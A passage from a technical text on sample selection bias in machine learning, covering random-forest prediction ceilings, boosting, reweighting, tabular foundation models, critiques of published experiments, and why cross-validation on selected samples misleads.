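A forest's prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so it must lie between the smallest and largest outcomes in the training data (*Stability of Random Forests and Coverage of Random-Forest Prediction Intervals*, 2023). *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) gives the example of forecasting corn yields from those of earlier years. No forecast can exceed the highest past yield, even when the trend points to a record, and the forests did no better than ordinary linear regression.

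In the example population every recorded price is below 0, so no forest trained on the records can predict more than 0 for any house. For any prediction rule $f$, the population risk is the noise plus the squared distance from the true relation:

$$R(f) = 0.5 + \mathbb{E}\big[(0.707x - f(x))^2\big]$$

For houses of average size or smaller, the true average price is at most 0, so the ceiling does not prevent a tree or forest from predicting it exactly. For larger houses the true average is above 0, and the closest permitted prediction is 0, which is a squared distance of $0.5x^2$ from the true average. Since $x^2$ averages 1 over the population and the larger houses account for half of that by symmetry, the extra risk is at least $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The best possible risk is 0.50, so the population risk of a tree or forest is at least 0.75.

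A forest would have a risk of 0.75 only if it predicted every small house correctly and exactly 0 for every large one. In practice its risk is higher, because its leaves average recorded prices that are mostly well below the ceiling. As the number of records grows and the leaves shrink, its predictions approach those of the perfectly flexible learner, whose risk is 1.10. The table gives the same calculation for other price ceilings.

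| Houses in the records | Highest possible prediction | Lowest possible risk for a forest | Risk of a forest with unlimited records | Risk of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest 90% | 1.28 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Cheapest 50% | 0 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Cheapest 25% | −0.67 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

When the cutoff is high, nearly all the loss of accuracy comes from the leaf averages and almost none from the ceiling. The straight line does better than the forest in every row, mainly because the true relation here is linear.

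### Boosting can exceed the ceiling but cannot follow a trend

Boosting adds trees instead of averaging them, so its predictions are not weighted averages of the outcomes. Each tree's output lies within the range of the errors it was fitted to, but the sum can fall outside the range of the outcomes. Suppose the records contain equal numbers of three kinds of house: small suburban ones at 200 thousand, large suburban ones at 300 and small central ones at 300. Boosting starts from the average, 267. With one split per tree and no shrinkage, the first tree might split on size, adding 33 for large houses and subtracting 17 for small ones. The predictions are now 50 too high for small suburban houses and 50 too low for small central ones. The second tree splits on location, adding 50 for central houses and subtracting 25 for suburban ones. The model then predicts 350 for a large central house,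 a kind missing from the records, although no recorded house is priced above 300.

The records contain no large central houses. For such a house the model predicts $267 + 33 + 50 = 350$, which is above every price in the records, and with more trees the prediction approaches 400. A forest cannot predict more than 300. Whether 400 is a good prediction depends on whether the two premiums add together, which we cannot determine from the records.

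Boosting's ability to predict values outside the training range is a drawback in some uses. *ForeCal* (2024) uses a random forest to correct the probabilities that a neural network outputs, because a forest trained on outcomes between 0 and 1 cannot predict a value outside that range.

Boosting gains little from it in the example population, because price depends on only one feature. With enough trees and records, the sum converges to the average recorded price at each size, which is always below 0. Boosting also cannot continue a trend past the edge of the data, because every tree is constant beyond its outermost split and so is their sum. If the records leave out every house larger than average, a tree, a forest and a boosted model all predict roughly 0 for the whole missing half. Adding trees does not remove the flattening near the edge. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021), which fits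 one forest to the errors of another model, found that its intervals missed the truth too often where the true signal was very high or very low. Most of the cases used for a prediction at those extremes lie closer to the centre of the data.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, ran an experiment that closely resembles a price ceiling. They turned 100 school-level word problems into tables, with a problem's input numbers and exact answer in each row. They trained on the 80% of rows with the lowest answers in a table of 128 rows and tested on the rest. In the test rows, 96% of the answers were above every training answer, but 82% of the rows had input numbers within their training ranges. They measured fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the test average, and negative for anything worse.

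| Method | Median $R^2$ on the top fifth of answers |
|---|---|
| Random forest | −4.30 |
| XGBoost (boosting) | −4.06 |
| LightGBM (boosting) | −3.35 |
| CatBoost (boosting) | −5.22 |
| Highest training answer, for every row | −1.67 |
| Straight-line regression | −0.76 |
| Quadratic regression | 0.94 |

All four tree methods did worse than a constant prediction at the ceiling, which fits the gap between 0.75 and 1.10 in the example population. Cheng and colleagues say that none of the four can output a value above the training maximum. This is true of the forest, but boosting can exceed the maximum, as the three kinds of house show. Still, the boosted models' scores suggest that this ability helped very little on these tables. The quadratic regression did well because many of the answers are short arithmetic formulas without noise, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do on noisy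 data such as house prices.

### When reweighting a forest makes no difference

Weighting each training case by its importance weight when averaging a leaf, the obvious remedy for selection on features, has almost no effect on a standard random forest in large samples (Young and Bühlmann, 2026, *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference*). As the leaves shrink, the cases within a leaf come to have nearly identical features and therefore nearly equal weights, so the weighted average is almost the same as the unweighted one.

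If the true average and the selection probability both change smoothly, halving the width of a leaf halves the variation in each, so the covariance in the formula for the leaf average's error falls to a quarter. The error from predicting one value across the whole leaf falls only by half. In small enough leaves, selection on features is therefore a minor source of error compared with the coarseness of the tree.

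The argument requires the true relation to be smooth. Every split must leave at least a fixed fraction of the cases on each side, and every feature must get a regular share of the splits, so that leaves shrink in all directions. The features must also have a density nowhere close to zero, which rules out regions that selection has emptied. Under these conditions, Young and Bühlmann's theory allows any rule for choosing splits, so a rule biased by selection does no lasting harm.

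Real trees are often far from this limit. Suppose there are 10 features and a tree has 1,024 equally deep leaves. Each path then makes ten splits, or one per feature, so a leaf still spans about half the range of every feature. With 30 features, a path of ten splits leaves at least 20 of them unsplit. In the most favourable case of Young and Bühlmann's bound, the squared error from coarse leaves is proportional to $(k/s)^{2/d}$, where $k/s$ is roughly the share of a tree's cases in one leaf and $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, halving this error requires each leaf to hold 1/32 of its previous share. Many developers also limit the depth of their trees to reduce noise. In all these situations, the mix of cases within a leaf can matter a good deal, as it did in the tree with one split.

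In simulations, weighting can help at realistic sample sizes. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) found that forests with importance weights usually beat standard ones when the training sample differed from the population only in its mix of features, though both got worse as the difference grew.

Young and Bühlmann study data in which cases come in related groups, such as repeated measurements of the same patients. A forest can predict such data more accurately if it weights the cases in each leaf to allow for their correlation. The best weights depend on the population in which the model will be used, even when the leaves are small. If that population differs from the one sampled, a forest with weights chosen to minimise error on the sample can be arbitrarily worse than one with the best weights, and even worse than a standard unweighted forest.

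### Feeding population information into the splits

A developer who knows the population's mix of features can also use it while growing the tree. Alvarez, Scott and colleagues (2023) do this in *Domain Adaptive Decision Trees* for classification trees that choose splits by information gain, the reduction in how mixed the classes are. Selection can bias two kinds of quantity in this calculation at each node. Alvarez and colleagues take the first, the share of cases that a question sends to each side, from the population instead of the sample. They cannot do the same for the second, the share of each class within a group, because they assume the population's outcomes are unknown. Instead, they pick one feature whose relation to the class seems to be the same in the sample and the population, measure the class shares separately for each value of that feature, and average them, weighting each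 value by its share of the population.

The town with central and new houses shows why both corrections are necessary. Age has the same distribution in the records as in the town, so correcting the shares on each side of a split on age changes nothing. But the prices of new houses vary much less in the records than in the town. Reweighting the outcomes so that central houses get half the weight restores the true variation, and the tree then splits on location.

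Alvarez and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 2017, predicting whether a low-income person had public health coverage from education, marital status, age, sex, citizenship and race. They trained trees on data from each of the 50 states and tested them on every state, giving 2,500 pairs. No node could hold less than 5% of the training data, so a tree had at most 20 leaves. Using the test state's distribution of features improved accuracy in 48% of the pairs, made no difference in 26% and lowered it in 26%. On average it recovered 16.6% of the accuracy lost by training on another state.

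The average was modest because, in these data, the states differed more in how coverage relates to each feature than in the distribution of the features, so the method's main assumption was often false. In the pairs where the relation was most nearly the same, the trees recovered 25.3% of the loss. With only tables of three features at a time, as official statistics might provide, they recovered 21.6%, and with tables of two features 17.5%. These figures are a little high because the experiments used the test states' outcomes to pick the feature for the second correction. Without such data, the developer needs an expert's judgement to pick it. *A Semi-supervised CART Model for Covariate Shift* (2024) uses a related method, applying importance weights to the training cases while the tree chooses its splits.

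### Trees against tabular foundation models

Since about 2022, boosted trees have competed with tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on very many datasets, mostly synthetic. The network takes a new training sample and the cases to predict as input, and needs no further fitting. One might hope this advance training makes these models less dependent on a biased sample.

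The best-known family, TabPFN, learned from synthetic datasets that its developers split at random into known cases and cases to predict. According to *From Tables to Time* (2025), the outcomes to predict therefore nearly always lay within the range of the known ones, and version 2 keeps its predictions within or close to that range. It was in effect trained for random samples. In the experiment with the top fifth of answers, version 2 had a median $R^2$ of −1.34, while version 2.5 reached 0.76, far above the tree methods. Sixteen times as much data did not make version 2.5's answers noticeably more exact on those rows.

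In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested selection that depends on both the features and the outcome. They removed 70% of one group, such as older people with high incomes in a bank's records, from the training data. They then compared models trained on 500 of the remaining cases with models trained on an unbiased sample of 500. The random forest had 50 trees, each with at most five levels of splits.

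| Dataset | Forest, unbiased → biased | TabPFN, unbiased → biased | Logistic regression, unbiased → biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 98% → 97% | 99% → 99% | 94% → 93% |
| Law students | 91% → 88% | 90% → 89% | 90% → 89% |
| Census incomes | 86% → 81% | 86% → 81% | 83% → 81% |

TabPFN lost less accuracy than the forest on two of these datasets and the same amount on the census data. There, the biased sample removed nearly all the advantage that either model had over logistic regression. These results are averages over five runs with small samples, so a one-point difference may be due to chance.

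A much larger comparison, *Beyond IID* (2026), covers 142 datasets and three kinds of test case: those drawn at random, those from a later period, and those from groups, such as hospitals, that are absent from the training data. Foundation models did best on random test cases and small datasets. They were competitive on later periods when the training set had at most 100,000 rows. Tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on unseen groups and on larger datasets. Several people behind the study work for the company that develops TabPFN, a foundation model, which makes the results unfavourable to such models more credible.

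Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three datasets where the test cases came from a different population than the training cases, and reported losses in AUC between 0.003 and 0.060. Mitra, whose synthetic training data came partly from tree ensembles, lost the most on a dataset of home loans in which the share of borrowers who repay differs between training and test cases. They ran no tree models on the same data, so the results cannot show whether tabular foundation models are more robust than trees.

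## Experiments that give the same biased data to several kinds of model

Laforgue and Clémençon gave the same biased samples to several kinds of model. Laforgue's doctoral thesis, *Deep Kernel Representation Learning for Complex Data and Reliability Issues* (2020), reports the results in full. Most of the training samples combined a large part that followed some selection rule with a small random part. The experimenters trained each model by ordinary ERM on the pooled sample, by ERM with weights that make the pooled sample resemble the population, and on the random part alone. Computing the weights requires the selection rule, which they knew because they wrote it. The experiments did not include a random sample as large as the pooled one, so they show how much the weights help but do not directly show how much selection harms performance.

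### Predicting a distance from coordinates

In the synthetic experiments, each case is a point whose features are its three coordinates, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The outcome is the point's distance from the origin. Laforgue trained four models on 1,000 points, with the software's default settings, and tested them on 300 random points. He selected the training points in twelve ways, and the table gives the mean squared errors for three of these.

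| Training sample | Method | Linear regression | Kernel ridge | Support vector | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 points nearer than 1.6 and 500 farther than 1.4 | Ordinary ERM | 0.458 | 0.068 | 0.0066 | 0.034 |
| | Weighted ERM | 0.459 | 0.063 | 0.0065 | 0.034 |
| 900 points nearer than 0.8 and 100 random | Ordinary ERM | 1.30 | 0.318 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| | Weighted ERM | 0.483 | 0.181 | 0.044 | 0.118 |
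| | 100 random points only | 0.484 | 0.340 | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| 900 points with a first coordinate within 0.1 of zero and 100 random | Ordinary ERM | 0.561 | 0.204 | 0.015 | 0.140 |
| | Weighted ERM | 0.480 | 0.161 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| | 100 random points only | 0.482 | 0.337 | 0.030 | 0.129 |

Laforgue added the rules that select on a coordinate because selecting on the distance, which is the target, might exaggerate the benefit of weighting. But both kinds of rule select on features. The coordinates determine the distance exactly, so they also determine a point's chance of selection under either kind of rule. The errors therefore come from models that are too simple or from regions with few points.

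The sample with 500 near and 500 far points does no harm. The median distance is about 1.5, so equal numbers from either side of it make up nearly a random sample, and weighting has almost nothing to correct. The only distortion is that points between 1.4 and 1.6 appear about twice as often as they should.

Linear regression does worst when near points dominate the sample. The distance grows equally in opposite directions, so the best linear formula ignores the coordinates and always predicts the average distance, 1.60. Its error is the variance of the distance, 0.45, which is about what the model achieved on the nearly random sample. In the sample with 900 near points, the average distance is only 0.69. Predicting 0.69 for every point gives an error of $0.45 + 0.91^2 = 1.28$, close to the 1.30 that Laforgue found. Weighting moves the prediction back to about 1.60 and the error to 0.48, though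 the model still doesn't capture how distance depends on the coordinates.

The other three models can follow the curve, and their main problem is that the sample has too few points where most of the population lies. Only about 89 of the 1,000 points in that sample are farther than 0.8 from the origin, compared with 89% of the population. These models' errors were four to six times as high as on the nearly random sample. Weighting can make the 89 points count for more, but it cannot add new ones, and the weighted errors were still about three to seven times as high.

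Weighting still helped kernel ridge regression because it relaxes the penalty in sparse regions. It also helped the forest a little by changing the splits and the averages in leaves that contain both near and far points.

The support vector model was already accurate, and weighting raised its average error in ten of the twelve scenarios, though in several by very little. Weighting lowered the forest's error in eleven. When 900 points had a first coordinate close to zero, weighting raised the support vector model's error from 0.015 to 0.038, which was worse than the 0.030 it got from the 100 random points alone. The 900 points were useful because their other two coordinates varied freely, so the model could learn how distance behaves over a wide range. A model that can fit the true relation has no bias for the weights to remove, and down-weighting those points discards much of their information.

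The error depends heavily on how much of the sample is random. When the sample had 500 near points and 500 random ones, instead of 900 and 100, the error of ordinary linear regression fell from 1.30 to 0.72, and the forest's fell from 0.145 to 0.052.

### Census incomes

The Adult dataset, from US census records, is a standard test for classifiers, which must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Laforgue and Clémençon suppose that a survey reaches highly educated people more easily because they tend to live in big cities. They trained on 5,900 people with 12 or more years of education and 100 people chosen at random, and tested on 1,500 others. In a second experiment, they trained on 9,900 middle-aged people and 100 random ones, and tested on 5,000. The scores are averages over 100 runs.

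| Over-represented group | Method | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly educated | Ordinary ERM | 63.95 | 42.73 |
| | Weighted ERM | 79.77 | 43.58 |
| | 100 random people only | 77.75 | 22.16 |
| Middle-aged | Ordinary ERM | 78.74 | 83.52 |
| | Weighted ERM | 80.90 | 84.09 |
| | 100 random people only | 77.96 | 80.46 |

Laforgue calls these figures "prediction scores" without defining them. The logistic regression scores look like percentages of correct answers. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a classifier that always predicts this is right about 76% of the time, and one trained on 100 random people should do slightly better.

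The forest's scores in the education experiment cannot be accuracies, because a forest trained on 100 random people would be right more than 22% of the time. In the age experiment, a forest trained on a random sample of the same size scored 80.46. The education experiment probably used a regression forest, which treats the answer as a number, 0 or 1. In scikit-learn, the Python library that Laforgue and Clémençon mention for applying their weights, the default score is $R^2$ for a regression forest and accuracy for a classification forest. An $R^2$ of 0.22 from 100 people and 0.43 from 6,000 would be unsurprising. If so, one can compare the forest's three education scores with each other, but not with those of logistic regression. On that comparison, the forest learned much more from the biased 6,000 than from the random 100, and weighting added less than a point, when the spread was between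 three and five.

Logistic regression did much worse with the 5,900 extra people than without them, and worse than always answering "no". The sample is extremely biased towards people with more education. The dataset records education as a level, where 9 is a high-school diploma and 13 a bachelor's degree, so a threshold of 12 excludes almost three quarters of the population. (Laforgue and Clémençon's slides on the same experiment put the threshold at 13.) People below the threshold appear only in the random part of the sample, so they make up only about 70 of the 6,000. A logistic model fitted to this sample is almost entirely a model of graduates, about half of whom earn more than $50,000.

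The weights raise the score by 16 points, to only two points above the score from the 100 random people. A rough calculation suggests why. To match the population, each person below the threshold must count about 200 times as much as each person above it. The average squared importance weight is then about 43, so the 6,000 weighted cases are equivalent to roughly 140 random ones. The weights prevent the 5,900 from doing harm, but those people add little information about everyone else.

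Selecting people by education produces covariate shift if education is one of the model's features, even though income depends on age in very different ways at different levels of education. Laforgue and Clémençon give that difference as the reason this experiment cannot count as covariate shift, but they would be right only if the model did not receive education as a feature. Their graphs show that age and education interact. An ordinary logistic regression gives each feature one coefficient and cannot represent the interaction, so its coefficients depend on the mix of people in the sample.

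When middle-aged people were the over-represented group, ordinary ERM on all 10,000 cases beat training on the 100 random people for both models. Weighting added about two points for logistic regression and half a point for the forest, which is about the same as the spread in the forest's score. Laforgue suggests that the effect is smaller because the relation between education and income varies less across age groups than the relation between age and income varies across education levels.

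#### Four learners and growing samples

Zadrozny's census experiment used the same dataset fifteen years earlier. Its biased samples had no random part, and the selection was milder, with people under 30 nine times as likely to enter as older people. If people under 30 are about 30% of the population, they make up almost 80% of such a sample. At each of several training sizes, up to about 20,000 people, she drew 50 biased samples and 50 random ones. She trained four kinds of classifier on each sample and measured the error rate on the full test set. Because the biased and random samples were the same size, the experiment directly measures the effect of selection on the error rate.

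| Learner | What happened as the biased sample grew |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | The gap to random samples shrank |
| Naive Bayes | The error on the population rose |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | It performed very well throughout |
| Soft-margin support vector machine | The error fell, but the gap to random samples did not shrink |

Naive Bayes gave the most striking result, because the limit it approached under selection was worse than the noisy estimates from a small sample. Young people are less often married and tend to work fewer hours, so over-representing them probably also distorted the weight the model gave to marriage and working hours. Selection did not harm naive Bayes in later tests by Fan and colleagues, but the feature that controlled selection in those tests had no bearing on the class, whereas age clearly does here.

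Zadrozny's logistic regression recovered with more data, while Laforgue's did worse than always giving the same answer. The milder bias in Zadrozny's experiment explains much of this difference. Reweighting her sample to match the population requires an average squared weight of about 2.5, against 43 in Laforgue's education experiment, and about a fifth of her sample came from the under-represented group, compared with about 1% in the education experiment. A logistic model is almost certainly misspecified for the data in both experiments, but in hers it has to predict for far fewer people of a kind that was rare in the training sample. The results for trees agree better across the two studies, with Zadrozny's C4.5 nearly unharmed and Laforgue's forest within a point of its weighted version.

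### Boston house prices

Laforgue and Clémençon's housing experiment selects on the outcome, so it is closer to the example population than the two census experiments, which select on features. The Boston dataset has about 500 records from around 1970, with attributes such as the number of rooms and neighbourhood statistics. Each record gives the median house value in a census tract, but the experiment treats it as a single house. They imagined having a large open dataset that leaves out the most expensive houses for privacy reasons, and a small random sample from a local estate agent. They set aside 100 houses for testing, and from the other 400 they took 250 of the cheapest and 50 at random. The table gives the mean squared error, in thousands of dollars squared, with its spread over 100 runs.

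| Method | Linear regression | Support vector regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM on 300 houses | 26.83 ± 8.13 | 98.63 ± 17.69 | 18.26 ± 7.00 |
| Weighted ERM on 300 houses | 25.71 ± 6.59 | 84.73 ± 15.27 | 17.94 ± 7.25 |
| 50 random houses only | 28.02 ± 7.57 | 85.05 ± 15.13 | 19.27 ± 7.30 |

Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Weighting reduced the forest's error by 0.32, while that error varied by about 7 from run to run. If the spread is a standard deviation, the standard error of each average over 100 runs is a tenth of it, about 0.7 for the forest and 0.8 for linear regression. The weighted and ordinary forests are then indistinguishable, and the gain of 1.12 for linear regression is weak evidence at best. Only the support vector model's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. Comparing errors run by run on the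 same test houses would be more precise, but the table does not include that comparison.

Laforgue takes these results to support weighting, which seems too generous for two of the three models. The results are better evidence that a few random cases can soften selection on the outcome. If the 250 houses are the cheapest of the 400, the price ceiling lies at the 62.5th percentile, and about 19 of the 50 random houses should be above it. Houses above the ceiling then make up about 6% of the pooled sample instead of 37.5%. Including them lets a forest predict much higher prices than it could with only the 250 cheap houses, when its limit would have been about 23 thousand dollars.

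In the example population, with unlimited data and a ceiling at the same percentile, a line fitted only to the cheap houses has a slope of 0.43 and a population risk of 0.75. The true slope is 0.71 and the best possible risk is 0.50. If one sixth of the sample is random, the slope rises to 0.52 and the risk falls to 0.64, so the random sixth removes a little under half of the excess risk.

The experiment does not measure how much selection raises the error in Boston, but the same formulas give a rough estimate. A linear model explains about 74% of the variance of Boston prices, which is about 84, so even the best line has an error of about 22. For normally distributed data, training on the pooled sample would raise the error to about 26.5, close to the 26.83 measured for ordinary ERM. Boston prices are not normal, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, it suggests that selection adds four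 or five points to the error, and that weighting removed only about one of them. The 50 random houses alone are unbiased, but with more than a dozen coefficients to estimate they give a noisy line, and this noise raised the error slightly more than the bias did.

The support vector model's error with weights, 84.73, is almost exactly the variance of the prices, so the model did no better than predicting the average price for every house. The default settings are probably the reason. Some Boston features, such as the property tax rate, run into the hundreds, and a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth then treats every house as far from every other. As we saw with kernel methods, the predictions fall back to the offset, which for support vector regression is roughly the median training price. In the pooled sample, that median lies at about the 33rd percentile of the population, some 4 thousand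 dollars below the average price. Predicting it gives an error of about $84 + 4^2 = 100$, close to the 98.63 in the table. So the largest improvement in the experiment comes from shifting a constant, much like the linear model's improvement on the distances.

The random houses also make weighting possible. In a later version of *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, Clémençon and Laforgue (2019) state that their method does not apply to truncated data, and that the samples together must cover everything that occurs in the population. The experiment therefore does not test a dataset containing only houses under a strict price ceiling, although many real records are limited in this way.

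Scikit-learn's maintainers removed the Boston data on ethical grounds in version 1.2, at the end of 2022. The dataset's creators had built one of its features from the share of Black residents in each town, on the assumption that racial segregation could raise house prices. The maintainers also objected that the original study, on air quality and house prices, had not adequately shown that this assumption was valid. Neither objection concerns selection, but both are good reasons to repeat the experiment on other housing data.

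### Selection on variables that nobody recorded

A developer often has neither a randomly drawn part of the sample nor a known selection rule. The training cases may differ from the population in ways that affect the outcome and that no feature captures. Brewer and Carlson (2024), in *Addressing sample selection bias for machine learning methods*, simulated this situation with several popular machine learning algorithms and found that selection on unobserved variables increased the algorithms' mean squared prediction error.

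The simulations also tested the usual remedies of weighting the training cases or adding the variables that influence selection as features. In an earlier version of the paper, *Addressing Sample Selection Bias for Machine Learning Methods*, Brewer and Carlson (2021) reported that these remedies often made the bias worse. Weights usually helped or did little harm in Laforgue's experiments, but his weights came from the true selection rule, including its dependence on price in the Boston experiment. Weights that a developer estimates from the features can only correct the mix of features.

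Such weights can do damage in the example population. Suppose the records contain only houses below the median price, and a developer weights each house by 1/p, where p is the share of houses of its size that are in the records. The weighted records have exactly the population's mix of sizes. A house of size 2 gets a weight of about 44, because only 2.3% of such houses are in the records, while a house of size −2 gets a weight of about 1. But the recorded houses of size 2 have unusually low prices for their size, so the developer gives the most weight to the most misleading records.

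| Line fitted to houses below the median price | Slope | Population risk |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| With weights that restore the mix of sizes | 0.29 | 1.09 |
| True relation | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Adding a variable that influences selection can cause similar errors. In the earlier example of working women, a model that included whether a woman has young children would wrongly predict higher wages for mothers, and a more flexible model would learn the same false pattern more precisely.

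Brewer and Carlson propose two corrections that, like Heckman's, estimate the effect of selection and remove it before training. In the 2021 version of the paper, these reduced prediction error in simulations with a high degree of selection, which leaves open how much they help when selection is mild. Brewer and Carlson then applied the corrections to predicting the vote share of incumbent US governors from earlier re-election bids. Governors who expect to lose may well retire, so past bids probably over-represent popular ones. As one would expect, ignoring this selection gave substantially higher predicted vote shares than the corrected method did. But governors who did not run have no vote share to check a prediction against, so the evidence that the correction improves predictions comes from the simulations.

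## Why validation on the same sample hides the failure

Developers seldom trust a model's average loss on the cases that trained it, because a flexible model can fit the quirks of those cases. In hold-out testing, the developer sets some cases aside at random, trains on the rest and measures the loss on the cases set aside. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. It divides the sample at random into $k$ parts, called folds, and trains $k$ models, each on all the folds but one. With $f_j$ for the model trained without fold $T_j$, the estimate is

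$$\hat{R}_{\text{CV}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{(x, y) \in T_j} L(y, f_j(x))$$

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines the bias of a validation estimate as its average difference from the risk where the model will be used. On a random sample the bias is small and comes mainly from training on slightly fewer cases. On a selected sample, the held-out cases passed through the same selection as the others, so cross-validation estimates $R_S(f)$, the expected loss among selected cases. It guards against overfitting but does not correct for selection. In the town with two districts, a hold-out test of the single price of 240 thousand gives a loss of about 14,400, but the true loss is 65,600. On the example population's records of houses below the median price, a hold-out test gives the straight line an error of 0.27, while the population risk is 0.95.

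Cross-validation on a non-random sample can give the wrong error rate even for the best possible classifier. Suppose this classifier is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 25% of hard cases, and the population is half easy and half hard. Its true error rate is 15%. Cross-validation gives 7% if easy cases make up 90% of the sample, and 23% if hard cases do.

Lenders face this problem because they learn whether applicants repay only if they approve them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Its usual process had accepted 39,579 applicants, and 39% of them went bad, meaning they fell at least three months behind. The company had also approved 1,967 applications at random, and 66% of those went bad. The paper also simulated a lender that keeps retraining on the people it accepts. Validation on accepted applicants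 predicted a bad rate of 1.4% among those the model would approve, but the rate on a representative sample was about 21%.

### Choosing the wrong model

Developers also use validation to choose the type of model, the penalty or the depth of a tree, and on a selected sample they make these choices for the wrong population. In the town with central and new houses, adding a second level of splits removes all of the one-split tree's loss, which is 0.43 in the records and 4.07 in the town. Validation on the records therefore puts the benefit of the second level at about a tenth of its true size. If prices are noisy, or the developer prefers the smaller tree when two scores are close, the developer may well choose the one-split tree.

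Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, measured how such a choice affects test error. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy cases from a curved relation. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2, so most test cases lay towards the edge of the training data. They varied the power of the importance weights from 0 (ordinary least squares) to 1 (full weighting). Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 when ordinary ten-fold cross-validation chose the power and 0.069 when the power was chosen using the test error itself. Ordinary cross-validation tends to choose a power near 0 because ordinary least squares minimises error on the training mix.

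The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on models for unfamiliar environments. When they used the same procedure to choose every method's settings, carefully tuned ERM matched most of the algorithms designed for such environments.

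### Fan and Davidson's experiment

In *ReverseTesting*, Fan and Davidson (2006) tested how well cross-validation ranks learners under selection on features. For each of five public datasets, they sorted the training cases by the first feature, deleted the first quarter, and left the test set unchanged. They then estimated the accuracy of four kinds of classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times with different folds. The table gives the estimated accuracy, then the accuracy on the test set, in per cent.

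| Dataset | Decision tree | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 94.4 → 98.9 | 95.7 → 98.5 | 96.6 → 98.0 | 96.7 → 99.0 |
| Iris | 92.9 → 92.0 | 94.0 → 88.0 | 93.9 → 84.0 | 86.9 → 66.0 |
| Pima | 72.6 → 73.5 | 76.9 → 72.4 | 77.7 → 75.0 | 77.3 → 72.0 |
| Vote | 95.3 → 97.0 | 91.2 → 91.8 | 92.0 → 97.8 | 94.4 → 99.3 |
| Wine | 72.2 → 55.6 | 75.3 → 55.6 | 71.6 → 72.2 | 77.7 → 66.7 |

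The cross-validation estimates were off by 6.2 points on average and by 20.9 at worst, for the support vector machine on Iris. They were too low on two datasets and mostly too high on the other three. Comparing four classifiers on each of the five datasets gives 30 pairs, and cross-validation picked the better classifier in 17 of them, compared with about 15 expected from random guessing.

The test sets seem to have been small. All the Wine scores are multiples of 1/18, which suggests 18 test cases and a standard error of about 11 points, so much of the gap could be due to chance. The decision tree and naive Bayes tied on Wine, but the paper names the tree as the winner and counts the cross-validation result as a mistake. The Iris scores are consistent with 50 test cases, and the 21-point gap there is far too large to be due to chance.

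Milder selection did less harm. On the newsgroup posts split by date, cross-validation ranked all four classifiers correctly for five of the six pairs of topics, and its accuracy estimates were off by 1.6 points on average. The exception in accuracy was the pair on the Middle East and guns, where cross-validation estimated the decision tree's error at 12.8% but the actual error was 20.3%.

### Reverse testing

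Fan and Davidson's alternative uses a set of population cases without known outcomes. To compare two learning algorithms, A and B, the developer takes these steps:

1. Train a model with A and another with B on the selected sample.
2. Use each model to label the population cases. This gives two labelled sets, one with A's labels and one with B's.
3. Train both algorithms on both sets, which makes four new models.
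4. Measure the accuracy of the four new models on the original sample, where the true outcomes are known.
5. If both algorithms do better when trained on A's labels, choose A. If both do better when trained on B's labels, choose B. Otherwise, declare the comparison undecided.

The procedure is based on the idea that more accurate labels should produce a more accurate model, whichever algorithm learns from them. It trains six models for each comparison, while ten-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times trains 2,000.

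Reverse testing picked the better learner in 84% of 50 comparisons, and cross-validation in 68%. Twenty of the 50 came from the newsgroup data, where the two methods made the same number of mistakes. On the 30 pairs from the deliberately biased datasets, reverse testing was right 25 times, wrong twice and undecided three times. It also ranked all 12 pairs correctly on data about charity donations and credit card fraud, while cross-validation ranked 7 correctly. Selection is less clearly the cause in those two cases. Fan and Davidson call the samples biased because the training and test sets contain different people or transactions, but that is true of any random split.

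Reverse testing ranks learners without estimating their accuracy, so a developer still does not know whether the winner is good enough. It also assumes that selection depends only on features, because the final comparison uses the selected sample. In the example population, with records only of houses below the median price, the straight line has a lower population risk than the perfectly flexible learner. With unlimited data, reverse testing cannot detect this. The flexible learner does better on the records when both are trained on its labels, and the straight line does better when both are trained on the line's labels, so the result is "undecided".

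The assumption about labels can also fail. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) tested a variant with deep networks for image recognition and found only limited evidence that a better first model leads to a better second one. A second model trained on the true labels of the population cases reached only 46.43% accuracy. The paper connects this result with the known ability of deep networks to learn well from noisy labels.

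### When people grade a share of an AI system's outputs

Companies that run AI systems can usually afford to have people grade only a small share of the outputs. According to Kawano and colleagues, the conversations that reach a grader are often those with a complaint or a flag, or those that happened to catch a reviewer's attention. Their simulation, which favoured rejected responses, drew on 68,371 user ratings. The users gave 81.7 points on average to the responses they chose and 54.1 to the ones they rejected, yet with 5% of responses graded the correlation between being graded and the rating was only 0.029 in size. By Meng's identity, which relates such a correlation to the error of an average, the sample is worth about

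$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{1}{0.029^2} \approx 63$$

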